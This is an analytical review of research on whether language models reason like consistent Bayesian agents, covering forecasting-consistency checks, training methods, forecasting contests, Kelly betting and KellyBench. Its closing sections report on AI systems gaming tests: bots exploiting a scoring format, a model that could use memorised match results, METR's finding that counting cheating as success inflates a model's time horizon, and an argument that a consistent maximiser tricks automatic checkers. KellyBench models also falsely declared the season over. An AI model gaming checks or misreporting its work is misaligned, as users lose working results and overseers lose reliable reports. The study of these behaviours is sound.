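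The study compares failures from variance to industrial accidents and failures from bias to the steady pursuit of a wrong objective. Omohundro and Yudkowsky expected advanced systems to look increasingly like consistent maximisers, but these results give that prediction little support on long, hard tasks. Developers can reduce variance by running a model several times and combining the answers, as averaging did for the forecasters and psychologists. This works for questions whose answers can be compared, but not for actions the model has already taken, such as deleting a file or sending a payment.

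## Experiments that make language models more consistent

Andrews and Sarkar found a correlation of 0.91 between coherence and accuracy, but it may partly reflect general ability. A stronger test would be to make one model more consistent and then measure its performance on something other than consistency. Few experiments isolate the effect of consistency in this way, because training that makes a model more consistent usually also teaches it something about the task.

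### Ten consistency checks

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured a correlation of this kind and then tried to use it. They took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles. All the questions concerned events in mid-2024, after the models' training data ended. The researchers combined them into groups of logically related questions and put each question separately to models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and o1-preview.

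Paleka and colleagues' main measure is again the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the model, but in a type of market where the model loses more for errors near 0 and 1. A model that gives a probability of 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its opposite loses about 0.01. One that gives 0.89 and 0.01 loses about 0.057, although both pairs are 0.1 away from adding up to 1. They count any loss of 0.01 or more as a failure.

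| Check | What consistency requires | Correlation with Brier score, forecasting sites | Correlation with Brier score, news | Failures by o1-mini, forecasting sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | 58% |
| Paraphrase | Same answer when the question is reworded | 0.57 | 0.13 | 56% |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 0.51 | 0.21 | 27% |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 | 65% |
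| And | P(A and B) no higher than either P(A) or P(B), and no lower than P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 24% |
| Or | P(A or B) no lower than either P(A) or P(B), and no higher than their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 | 48% |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 | 60% |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 | 41% |
| Double conditional | The same rule for a chain of three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | 30% |
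| Expected evidence | P(A) = average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B), weighted by the probabilities of B and not B | 0.20 | −0.11 | 47% |
| All ten together | | 0.62 | 0.49 | |

A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters had worse Brier scores. The two conditional checks predicted accuracy best on both sets of questions, probably because they are hard to pass without a stable view of how events are connected. For example, a forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks, but it fails the conditional check because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

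General ability probably explains part of the correlation. The models' error rates on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 on the forecasting-site questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The ten checks together correlated slightly more strongly with Brier scores than the exam did. The correlations were higher still (0.85 and 0.66) with a second measure, which compares each violation with the random error expected from a forecaster who estimates probabilities by simulation. But Paleka and colleagues tested only a limited selection of forecasters, so the figures for individual checks are uncertain.

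### Correcting the forecasts

Paleka and colleagues then built a program, ArbitrageForecaster, that removes inconsistencies from a model's forecasts. Given a question, it writes a related one and asks the model both. It then finds the consistent probabilities that a trader would use to bet against the two answers, and returns the one for the original question. If the model gives 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its opposite, the program changes these to about 0.45 and 0.55 and returns 0.45. It can also correct its corrected answers again. When the related question is about the opposite event, each extra round doubles the number of calls to the model, so four rounds require 16 calls.

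When the researchers corrected GPT-4o mini's forecasts for a chosen consistency check, the forecasts violated that check less. Correcting for negation and paraphrase together improved consistency on both checks. But the forecasts did not reliably become more consistent on other checks, or more accurate as measured by the Brier score, which is an independent measure because it compares forecasts with actual outcomes.

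This is consistent with the theorem that for every incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast is sure to score better, because the theorem concerns the total score across both questions. In the example, the correction reduces the total squared error by 0.005 whether or not the event happens. But the user asked only the original question, and moving that answer from 0.5 to 0.45 makes it worse if the event happens. In effect, the program averages two answers from the same model to the same question, one of them asked in reverse, which helps little if both answers share the same mistake.

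The trial used one small, now old model and corrected only for negation, paraphrase and expected evidence. It left out the conditional checks that best predicted accuracy. The trial shows that a model can become more consistent without becoming more accurate, but correcting for those conditional checks might improve accuracy.

Training can also make a model's beliefs more coherent. In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, Betz and Richardson (2023) trained small language models on artificial texts and then on texts the models generated. The models' beliefs gradually became more consistent with the laws of logic and probability. The experiment tested consistency in an artificial setting, so it cannot show whether such training improves performance on real tasks.

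### Learning from a Bayesian's guesses

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence of transfer. In its main task, a model recommends one of three flights to a simulated traveller, whose choice depends on departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The model is not told how much the traveller cares about each of these, but after each of five rounds it is told which flight the traveller preferred.

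There are only 624 possible sets of preferences, so a program called the Bayesian Assistant can calculate the exact probability of each. It begins by treating them all as equally likely. When the traveller chooses a flight, the program rules out every set of preferences that would have led to a different choice. If 208 sets remain, the probability of each rises from 1 in 624 to 1 in 208.

Qiu and colleagues trained three open-weight models on ten conversations per traveller. One version of each model learned to copy the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, including its wrong guesses. Another learned to give the correct answer, the traveller's actual choice. They then tested the models on new sets of flights. The table gives the percentage of the traveller's choices that each model predicted after one round and after five.

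| Model | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the Bayesian's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 / 37 | 50 / 61 | 57 / 76 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36 / 38 | 48 / 62 | 57 / 75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 / 37 | 43 / 53 | 55 / 68 |

The Bayesian Assistant scored 58% after one round and 81% after five, compared with 33% for random guessing. Before training, the models learned almost nothing from the later rounds. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* explains that untrained models often use simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest flight. Asking them to reason step by step, or giving them 30 rounds, did not help much.

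Both kinds of training taught the models about flights and travellers, so the fairest comparison is between the two trained versions. After five rounds, models trained to copy the Bayesian Assistant were 13 to 15 percentage points more accurate than those trained on the correct answers. Accuracy was measured by whether the models predicted the traveller's actual choice, rather than by whether they agreed with the Assistant.

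Models learn better from the Bayesian Assistant, which is often wrong, than from the correct answers, probably because the correct answers contain details that nobody could infer from the conversation. Suppose the evidence so far gives flight 1 a 50% chance of being the traveller's choice and the other two flights 25% each. The correct answer will be one of the other two flights half the time, whereas the Bayesian Assistant always recommends flight 1. A model with unlimited examples could learn from either source that flight 1 is the best guess, but with only 6,240 conversations it learns this more easily from the Bayesian Assistant.

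The trained models also improved at recommending hotels and at choosing real products in a simulated online shop. The shop result matters most because an exact Bayesian model of the shop would be hard to write. Still, all three tasks involve working out what a customer wants, so the results do not show that the training would improve performance on other kinds of task, such as medical diagnosis.

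The trained models also did better than people, who scored 39% after one round and 47% after five on a sample of 48 travellers. This is weak evidence of superhuman performance, because the participants had no comparable training and the simulated travellers followed a simple formula. The Bayesian Assistant used that formula, so training on its guesses taught the models how these travellers choose as well as how to update. If its formula had been wrong, the models would have learned its mistakes too.

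### What the trained model learned

A model could copy a Bayesian's recommendations without forming beliefs about the traveller. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues looked for such beliefs inside the models from Qiu and colleagues' experiment, mainly Gemma (*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, 2026). The version trained on the Bayesian's guesses agreed with the Bayesian Assistant's recommendation 84% of the time, and the version trained on correct answers did so 69% of the time. Changing the order of the earlier rounds made no significant difference, as Bayes' rule requires.

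The researchers fitted simple formulas to estimate a network's beliefs about a traveller's preferences from its internal activity. They then used these estimates in an exact expected-utility calculation. For the Bayesian-trained model, agreement rose only from 84% to 86%, so the model was already using its beliefs almost as well as it could. For the model trained on correct answers, agreement rose from 69% to 78%, so that model had useful information about the traveller that it did not fully use in its recommendations.

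Tsvilodub and colleagues also altered the beliefs directly. They replaced part of a model's internal activity with a pattern typical of a different belief, such as a strong preference for cheap flights, and checked whether the recommendation changed exactly when it should. The Bayesian-trained model responded correctly 77% of the time and the other model 52%, where chance is about 50%. Inserting the Bayesian-trained model's beliefs into the other model raised its score to 61%, so better beliefs account for only part of the difference.

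These scores measure agreement with the Bayesian Assistant, so they are not further evidence that the training improves results. They do suggest that the training works by teaching the model something like Bayesian updating, though imperfectly and in a form spread across many parts of the network, and that the model's recommendations depended on the beliefs it formed.

### Rewards for honest confidence

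Mehul Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models with reinforcement learning to answer questions and state how confident they were in each answer. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so it gives a model no reason to admit uncertainty. Damani and colleagues subtracted a Brier penalty:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the model's stated confidence. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being correct. If the model states 0.7, its expected reward is 0.7 − 0.21 = 0.49. If it claims to be certain, the expected reward is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.40. In general, for an answer with probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

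p² − (q − p)²

The expected reward for an answer is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, the probability that the answer is correct. It is then p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be correct. The reward therefore doesn't favor a worse answer just because the model can be more certain about it.

Not every proper scoring rule has this second property. Suppose the penalty were the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. An honest model with a 50% chance of being correct would expect a reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. It would do better by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0, for a reward of 0. Under the Brier penalty, the honest answer has an expected reward of 0.25, and the deliberately wrong one still gets 0. Damani and colleagues prove that their reward encourages both correct answers and calibrated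 confidence, and that other proper scoring rules can do the same if the penalty has an upper limit.

In their experiments, the new reward greatly improved calibration on the training tasks and on others, without making the answers less accurate. Ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse. The researchers measured calibration by comparing the model's stated confidence with whether its answers were correct, so the measure did not depend on the model's consistency with itself. But the measure was closely related to the training reward, and the new reward mainly made the model's confidence more reliable rather than its answers more often correct.

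Reliable confidence estimates can still improve decisions. The overconfident models in Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment lost money by accepting tasks they could not do, and accurate estimates would have helped them avoid some of those losses. Damani and colleagues also found that when a model answers the same question several times, giving more weight to its more confident answers can improve accuracy. Their training method, unlike ArbitrageForecaster, uses the correct answers, so a model learns how often it is right and how to state that probability.

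### Training on a payoff-maximiser's choices

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained GPT-4o to choose like *Homo economicus*. Their training examples came from a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. In one set of payoffs, both players get 45 if they cooperate and 15 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the other player gets 10.

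Before training, GPT-4o cooperated 97% of the time as first mover, compared with 30% for people in an earlier experiment, and it hardly responded to changes in the payoffs. Lu and colleagues trained it on 400 worked examples with different payoffs. Each showed how to calculate the most profitable choices against an opponent who cooperated as often as the people had.

After training, the model always defected as second mover, which is the most profitable choice, since 90 beats 45 and 15 beats 10. But it always cooperated as first mover, even though its stated beliefs favored defecting. With the payoffs above, its stated probability that an opponent would cooperate was 50% after cooperation and 47% after defection, which makes cooperating first worth 27.5 points on average and defecting about 50. Cooperating first was also the worse choice in the other five versions of the game, judged by the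 model's average stated beliefs. The researchers suspect that this behavior came from the training data, which included many examples in which cooperating first was best.

The model's mistake might not have lowered its score against people. Given the choices people made in the earlier experiment, always cooperating as first mover would have earned an average of 29.6 points across the six versions, compared with 28.1 for always defecting. The model's stated beliefs were wrong, and acting on them would have earned it slightly fewer points.

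The training also did not carry over fully to two other games. In the trust game, one player can invest with another, who then either shares the proceeds or keeps them. Keeping them always pays more, but the trained model shared them 55% of the time. In the ultimatum game, the earlier problem of dividing 100 between two players, the model refused every offer of 15, even though refusing left it with 10.

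Lu and colleagues scored these games by comparing the model's choices with those of the intended agent, not by how much it earned. They then tested the model in a simulated market, where two copies of it set prices for competing products. In theory, the competitive price is 1.47, at which the sellers together earn about 45, and the monopoly price is 1.93, at which they earn about 67. When the instructions encouraged high prices, the untrained GPT-4o set prices closer to the monopoly level than the trained model did. The trained model therefore probably earned less, although its training was meant to make it maximise its own payoff. This resembles the traveller's dilemma, in which two players who each pursue their own gain can both end up poorer, but the test had only three runs for each set of instructions.

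On tests unrelated to games, the fine-tuned models resisted attempts to obtain harmful answers better than GPT-4o did, but answered short factual questions about as accurately as it did. The later reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini behaved like the intended agent without such training. They almost never cooperated in these games, except when accepting offers in the ultimatum game, and their choices were consistent with their stated beliefs.

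### Controllers and Dutch-book training

Two proposals would build Bayesian reasoning into AI systems more directly, but neither includes evidence of better task performance. Papamarkou and colleagues give example designs for a Bayesian controller but don't report a trial. They say a good controller should make better decisions within a fixed budget, with fewer unnecessary tool calls and fewer wrong or unsafe actions at a given level of risk.

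Andrews and Sarkar suggest, but do not test, using the guaranteed profit from a Dutch book against the model as a penalty during training. Developers would then not need a separate reward model to judge consistency. The penalty could not work alone, because on Andrews and Sarkar's stock questions a model could avoid it entirely by treating the four ranges of returns as equally likely every day, whatever the data showed.

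A proper scoring rule already encourages coherence, because probabilities that match the true frequencies are coherent. But developers can calculate the Dutch-book penalty without knowing outcomes, so they could use it to train a model on questions about events many years away. To test whether the penalty helps, they could train two copies of a model with the same scoring-rule reward, add the penalty for only one, and compare their Brier scores on new questions.

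## Forecasting contests, markets and long tasks

Researchers also use scores on new questions to compare AI forecasters with the best human ones. The scores depend on what happens, so consistency helps a system only if it makes the forecasts more accurate. But competing systems differ in their language models, data and methods, so it is easier to measure a system's accuracy in a contest than to explain it.

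### How AI compares with superforecasters

ForecastBench, an ongoing contest run by the Forecasting Research Institute, takes half its questions from prediction sites and generates the rest from data such as share prices and economic statistics. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.101 for the best language model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for superforecasters. It projected that AI would match them in late 2026.

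In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had probably matched superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction sites, which no AI had done before. Many of these questions concern one-off events, for which past data is less useful.

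The superforecasters in this comparison answered their questions in July 2024, and today's systems answer different ones. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the AI entrants keep improving while the human baseline stays the same. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the dispute, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

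The organisers compare scores on different questions from prediction sites by subtracting the Brier score of the market price from each forecaster's own. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) used these differences to test 527 entries against the market. The superforecasters beat it by 0.017 on their 57 settled questions, and Cassi's system beat it by 0.022. But after a correction for the number of tests, no entry was clearly better than the market, and 442 were clearly worse. Dominus describes this as losing to a price the forecasters had seen, which is a little harsh because the calculation uses the price on the day forecasts were due, and the price they saw was ten days older and slightly less accurate.

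Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) reports a fairer contest, in which people and machines answered the same 99 questions between January and April 2026. Metaculus pooled the forecasts of ten professionals and of ten bots that had done best on other questions, and compared the two teams:

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for it)

The bots averaged −1.25 in 2026, which means they typically gave the actual outcome about 1% less probability than the professionals did. A similar team of bots had averaged −20 in the second quarter of 2025, or about 18% less. The margin of error for the 2026 result runs from −4.87 to 2.37, so either team may have been better. Individually, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it, whereas the bots had an hour and a half.

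On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world, and the cup covers only four months. These results are good evidence that AI has roughly matched very good human forecasters on questions about the next few months, but not yet that its forecasting is superhuman.

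### Search, pooling and calibration

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Several copies of a language model research a question separately. Each chooses its next search based on what it has already found, then gives a probability. A supervisor model looks for disagreements among the copies, searches for facts that would settle them, and produces one forecast. A formula then corrects that forecast for a known bias. Cassi's system also searches for news, combines several models, and has another model review their reasoning.

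Alur and colleagues tested what each source of information contributed on 76 ForecastBench questions from prediction sites.

| Basis of the forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.116 |
| Language model and market price | 0.103 |
| Market price alone | 0.096 |
| Language model and search | 0.085 |
| Language model, search and market price | 0.075 |
| Superforecasters' median | 0.074 |

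Search helped most, even though the researchers blocked the main prediction markets from the search results. The second and third rows show a failure of reasoning. A model given the price can always repeat it, so a correct Bayesian would not expect to do worse than the price, but the model did. ForecastBench's own baseline models have the same fault. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100, Dominus finds that they score 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, but would score 70.9 by copying it.

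These tests replayed past events, and Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of the search results revealed something from after the forecast date. A search limited to earlier articles can still return later information because it is hard to tell when an article was published or last updated. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, calls theirs the most careful claim of parity but says it does not rule out leaks or chance. On a harder set of 1,610 questions from busy markets, the system scored 0.126 and the market 0.111. Combining the two gave better forecasts than either alone, so the system had some information that the market price lacked.

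Pooling forecasts helps up to a point. In Metaculus's contest, the best bot scored −4.51 against the professionals, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots. Alur and colleagues found that a simple average of several runs was hard to beat. When they asked a language model to weigh the forecasts, it gave too much weight to outliers and did worse than the simple average. Their supervisor therefore looks up facts instead.

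The last step corrects a habit of hedging. Where the evidence supports 85%, a model may say 60%. *Platt scaling* moves such forecasts away from 50% by a formula fitted to earlier questions:

corrected log-odds = a × log-odds + b

If a is 2 and b is 0, a forecast of 60% becomes 69%, and one of 80% becomes 94%. On all 498 questions in their main test, Alur and colleagues' forecasts scored 0.123 without search and 0.114 with the best search. The complete system scored 0.108, so the supervisor and the correction may together have improved the score by about two thirds as much as search did, although the last two runs may have differed in other ways.

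Metaculus also asked bot makers about their methods, and its *What AI forecasting strategy works best* compares the answers with the scores of about 40 bots. A bot's score had a correlation of 0.42 with using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast and 0.33 with collecting text directly from web pages. The correlation was 0.02 for estimating base rates explicitly and −0.30 for pushing forecasts away from 50%. Newer models may hedge less, which would make that last adjustment harmful. None of the correlations for the 33 features was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The survey therefore cannot show that a technique is useless, but there is no sign in it that bots with more explicit probability methods did better.

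Some designers build more of the Bayesian agent into their systems. The system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) keeps an explicit belief state over up to ten steps of research. It runs five trials, averages their log-odds and applies Platt scaling. For one source of economic data, it replaces the language model with a statistical method that looks for similar past cases.

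In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen gives a simpler explanation of the machines' success. People often use judgement because proper analysis would take too long, whereas an AI can do a week of research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. The forecaster also says that AI agents still sometimes misapply probability and are sometimes overconfident. If the forecaster is right, AI agents have caught up with people mostly by gathering more evidence and reading it competently, rather than by reasoning more coherently.

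### Questions that remain difficult

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* includes conditional forecasts among the kinds of question on which AI's ability is still unproven. An example is how likely a stock market crash would be if a particular party won an election. About a year before the essay appeared, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did much worse on these than on ordinary questions. An ideal Bayesian would need no separate skill for them, because it could divide the probability that the party wins and a crash happens by the probability that the party wins. The weakness therefore suggests that the systems' answers did not come from a single consistent set of beliefs. It also fits Paleka and colleagues' finding that conditional checks were the best predictors of a model's accuracy.

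Progress in AI is also difficult to forecast, and both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it. In the summer of 2026, for instance, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of unsolved mathematics problems, that year. Starting from base rates works well when the future resembles the past, but it may have misled them here. But successes in AI tend to happen together, so these errors may amount to one large mistake rather than many independent ones.

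### The Kelly rule

A bettor needs good probabilities and also has to decide how much to stake. In 1956 John Kelly worked out the stake that makes money grow fastest in the long run:

share of wealth to stake = (r × p − (1 − p)) / r

Here p is the probability of winning and r is the profit on each unit staked if the bet wins. If a bet has a 55% chance of doubling the stake and otherwise loses it, p is 0.55 and r is 1, so a bettor following the rule stakes 10% of current wealth each time.

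| Share staked on each bet | Typical growth per bet if it wins 55% of the time | Typical growth per bet if it wins 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.4% | −0.1% |
| 10% | +0.5% | −0.5% |
| 20% | 0.0% | −2.0% |
| 40% | −4.4% | −8.3% |

At a 10% stake, wealth typically grows by about 65% over 100 bets. Staking more raises the average result but lowers the typical one, because a few very large wins pull the average up. An agent whose utility is money would stake everything every time. After ten bets, its average wealth would be 2.6 times its starting wealth, but it would have a 99.7% chance of being left with nothing. The Kelly bettor also maximises expected utility, but its utility is the logarithm of wealth, which puts an infinite penalty on losing everything.

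The table also shows why overconfidence is costly. A bettor who believes the chance of winning is 60% will stake 20%, and if the true chance is 55%, this wipes out all the growth. Professional gamblers therefore often stake only a fraction of what the formula recommends. In this example, halving the stake reduces it to 10%, which is what the formula recommends for a 55% chance.

Kelly betting is closely linked to Bayes' rule, and *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (2026) uses this link to compare forecasting models. Suppose two forecasters start with 50 units of money each. One gives an event an 80% chance, the other gives it 40%, and they bet against each other by the Kelly rule at a price of 0.6. If the event happens, the first forecaster ends up with two thirds of the money. Under Bayes' rule, someone who initially gave the two forecasters' models equal probability would now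 give the first a probability of two thirds. Betting therefore moves money towards better forecasters in the same way that Bayesian updating moves belief towards better models, which helps to explain why market prices are hard to beat.

### A season of football betting

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) had five language models bet on the 2023–24 English Premier League season. Each model received decades of match records and wrote its own prediction programs. It then placed bets at real bookmakers' odds on about 120 match days, receiving new results after each. Each model's reward was the change in the logarithm of its money, so the Kelly rule was the right policy. Each model played the season five times.

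| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Forecast error above the market's (log loss) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 0.080 |

The models shouldn't be faulted just for failing to beat the bookmakers, who keep a margin of about 5% and beat most people too. But the rules allowed bets of a penny, so an agent that correctly estimated it had no advantage could have kept almost all its money. On average, every model finished with less than that.

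The models could describe the right policy but often failed to carry it out. Nearly all of them discussed the Kelly rule, but in seven of the 25 runs the model wrote code for it and never used it when betting. In one of these runs, Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function, could not get its betting commands to work, and eventually bet 98% of its remaining money on one match by accident. Claude Opus 4.6 identified its program's estimate for a Burnley match as implausible but followed the program anyway. In eight runs, a model declared the season over while matches remained.

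Models also adapted too little. They lost 11% on average in runs where they kept revising their programs, and 70% in runs where they never did. The stronger models were also the ones that adapted, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of adapting. In one run, GPT-5.4 sensibly concluded that it could not beat the market and switched to penny bets.

A Bayesian controller like the one Papamarkou and colleagues propose could have required the Kelly formula to set every stake. That would have prevented the accidental bet but would not have produced a profit, because Grady and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to forecasts that were worse than the market's. The formula sets the largest stakes when a model's probabilities differ most from those implied by the odds, which is where a poor model is most likely to be wrong. A useful controller would need to learn from its losses to give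 the model's probabilities less weight.

The test covers one season, and newer models have since replaced all five. But trading tests from 2025 had similar results. In StockBench, language models traded shares over several months, and most struggled to do better than buying and holding them.

Some AI developers report real profits. The Hindustan Times says that FutureSearch, whose bot came fifth in the Metaculus Cup, had gained 6% since June on $100,000 in the prediction market Kalshi by betting where its AI disagrees with the price. A developer at Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million there in seven months. With fair bets, the chance of doing that is at most about 1 in 55,000, whatever the staking strategy. A few of a very large number of customers might still manage it by luck, but Preseen's bots have also done well in independent contests, which makes skill more likely. Astral Codex Ten's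 *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports another founder's claim to be beating the stock market by 25%. People tend to hear about such traders because they won, so these cases are weak evidence of how AI traders do on average.

### Superhuman results by another route

AI has improved much more decisively in mathematics. When the research organisation Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. QbitAI reported in September 2026, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version with 43 problems. The test doesn't directly compare AI with people, but few if any mathematicians could answer so many questions from so many specialities.

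Developers usually build such models with the same pretraining and reinforcement learning as other language models. The training aims for a high expected reward, but developers don't have to give the finished model a prior over possible solutions, a rule for updating it or a utility function. AlphaZero did have a separate search that compared the estimated values of its moves. A language model working on a proof writes out its reasoning, and training has made it more likely to use the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers.

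A defender of the 2012 claim could reply that the model must have learned something close to rational inference to succeed. That may be true, since the networks trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses did form usable beliefs about travellers. But if so, the rationality came from training on results, and the designers did not need to build it in. It may also be confined to the tasks that training covered. In mathematics, as in chess, a checker can mark millions of attempts quickly and correctly, while a football season takes nine months and gives one noisy result. This is probably one reason language models can excel at research mathematics when models only months older could not keep to a staking rule.

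### Whose utility the score measures

A machine can also score higher without doing better work. Some Metaculus questions asked for a whole number, such as how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month, but accepted a smooth curve over all values as a forecast. Some bot makers programmed their bots to put all the probability in narrow spikes at the whole numbers. This raised the bots' scores without improving their estimates of how many aircraft Airbus would deliver. An ideal Bayesian would do the same, because the number of deliveries must be whole. The fault was in the question format, and Metaculus converted such questions to one that removed the advantage.

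KellyBench had a similar weakness, because the models' training data included the season's results. GPT-5.4 wrote in its reasoning that it knew Burnley had lost 3–0 to Manchester City but had to rely on its prediction program instead. An agent that cared only about its bankroll would have used the result if it could avoid being caught. Grady and colleagues had told the models that they would lose everything unless they followed a rule-based strategy, and saw no sign of cheating. However, they warn that a later model could choose a rule because the rule favours teams the model remembers winning.

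The largest known effect of this kind appears in a measurement by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR defines a model's *time horizon* as the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, and at over 270 hours if it counts as success. METR considers neither figure robust, partly because its tasks are too short to measure such long horizons. Even so, the same behaviour scores about 24 times higher when results that the designers did not want count as success.

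Russell's objection to fixed objectives applies here to a system that people already use. Suppose a model can complete a programming task honestly 40% of the time, or can trick the automatic checker 90% of the time. If only the checker's verdict counts, cheating has the higher expected score, so a consistent maximiser always cheats and the user never gets a working program. A less consistent maximiser that sometimes worked honestly would serve the user better. For honesty to score better, the developers would have to catch more than 56% of otherwise successful tricks and score them as failures. On a harder task, where honest work succeeds only 10% of the time, they would have to catch more than 89%.
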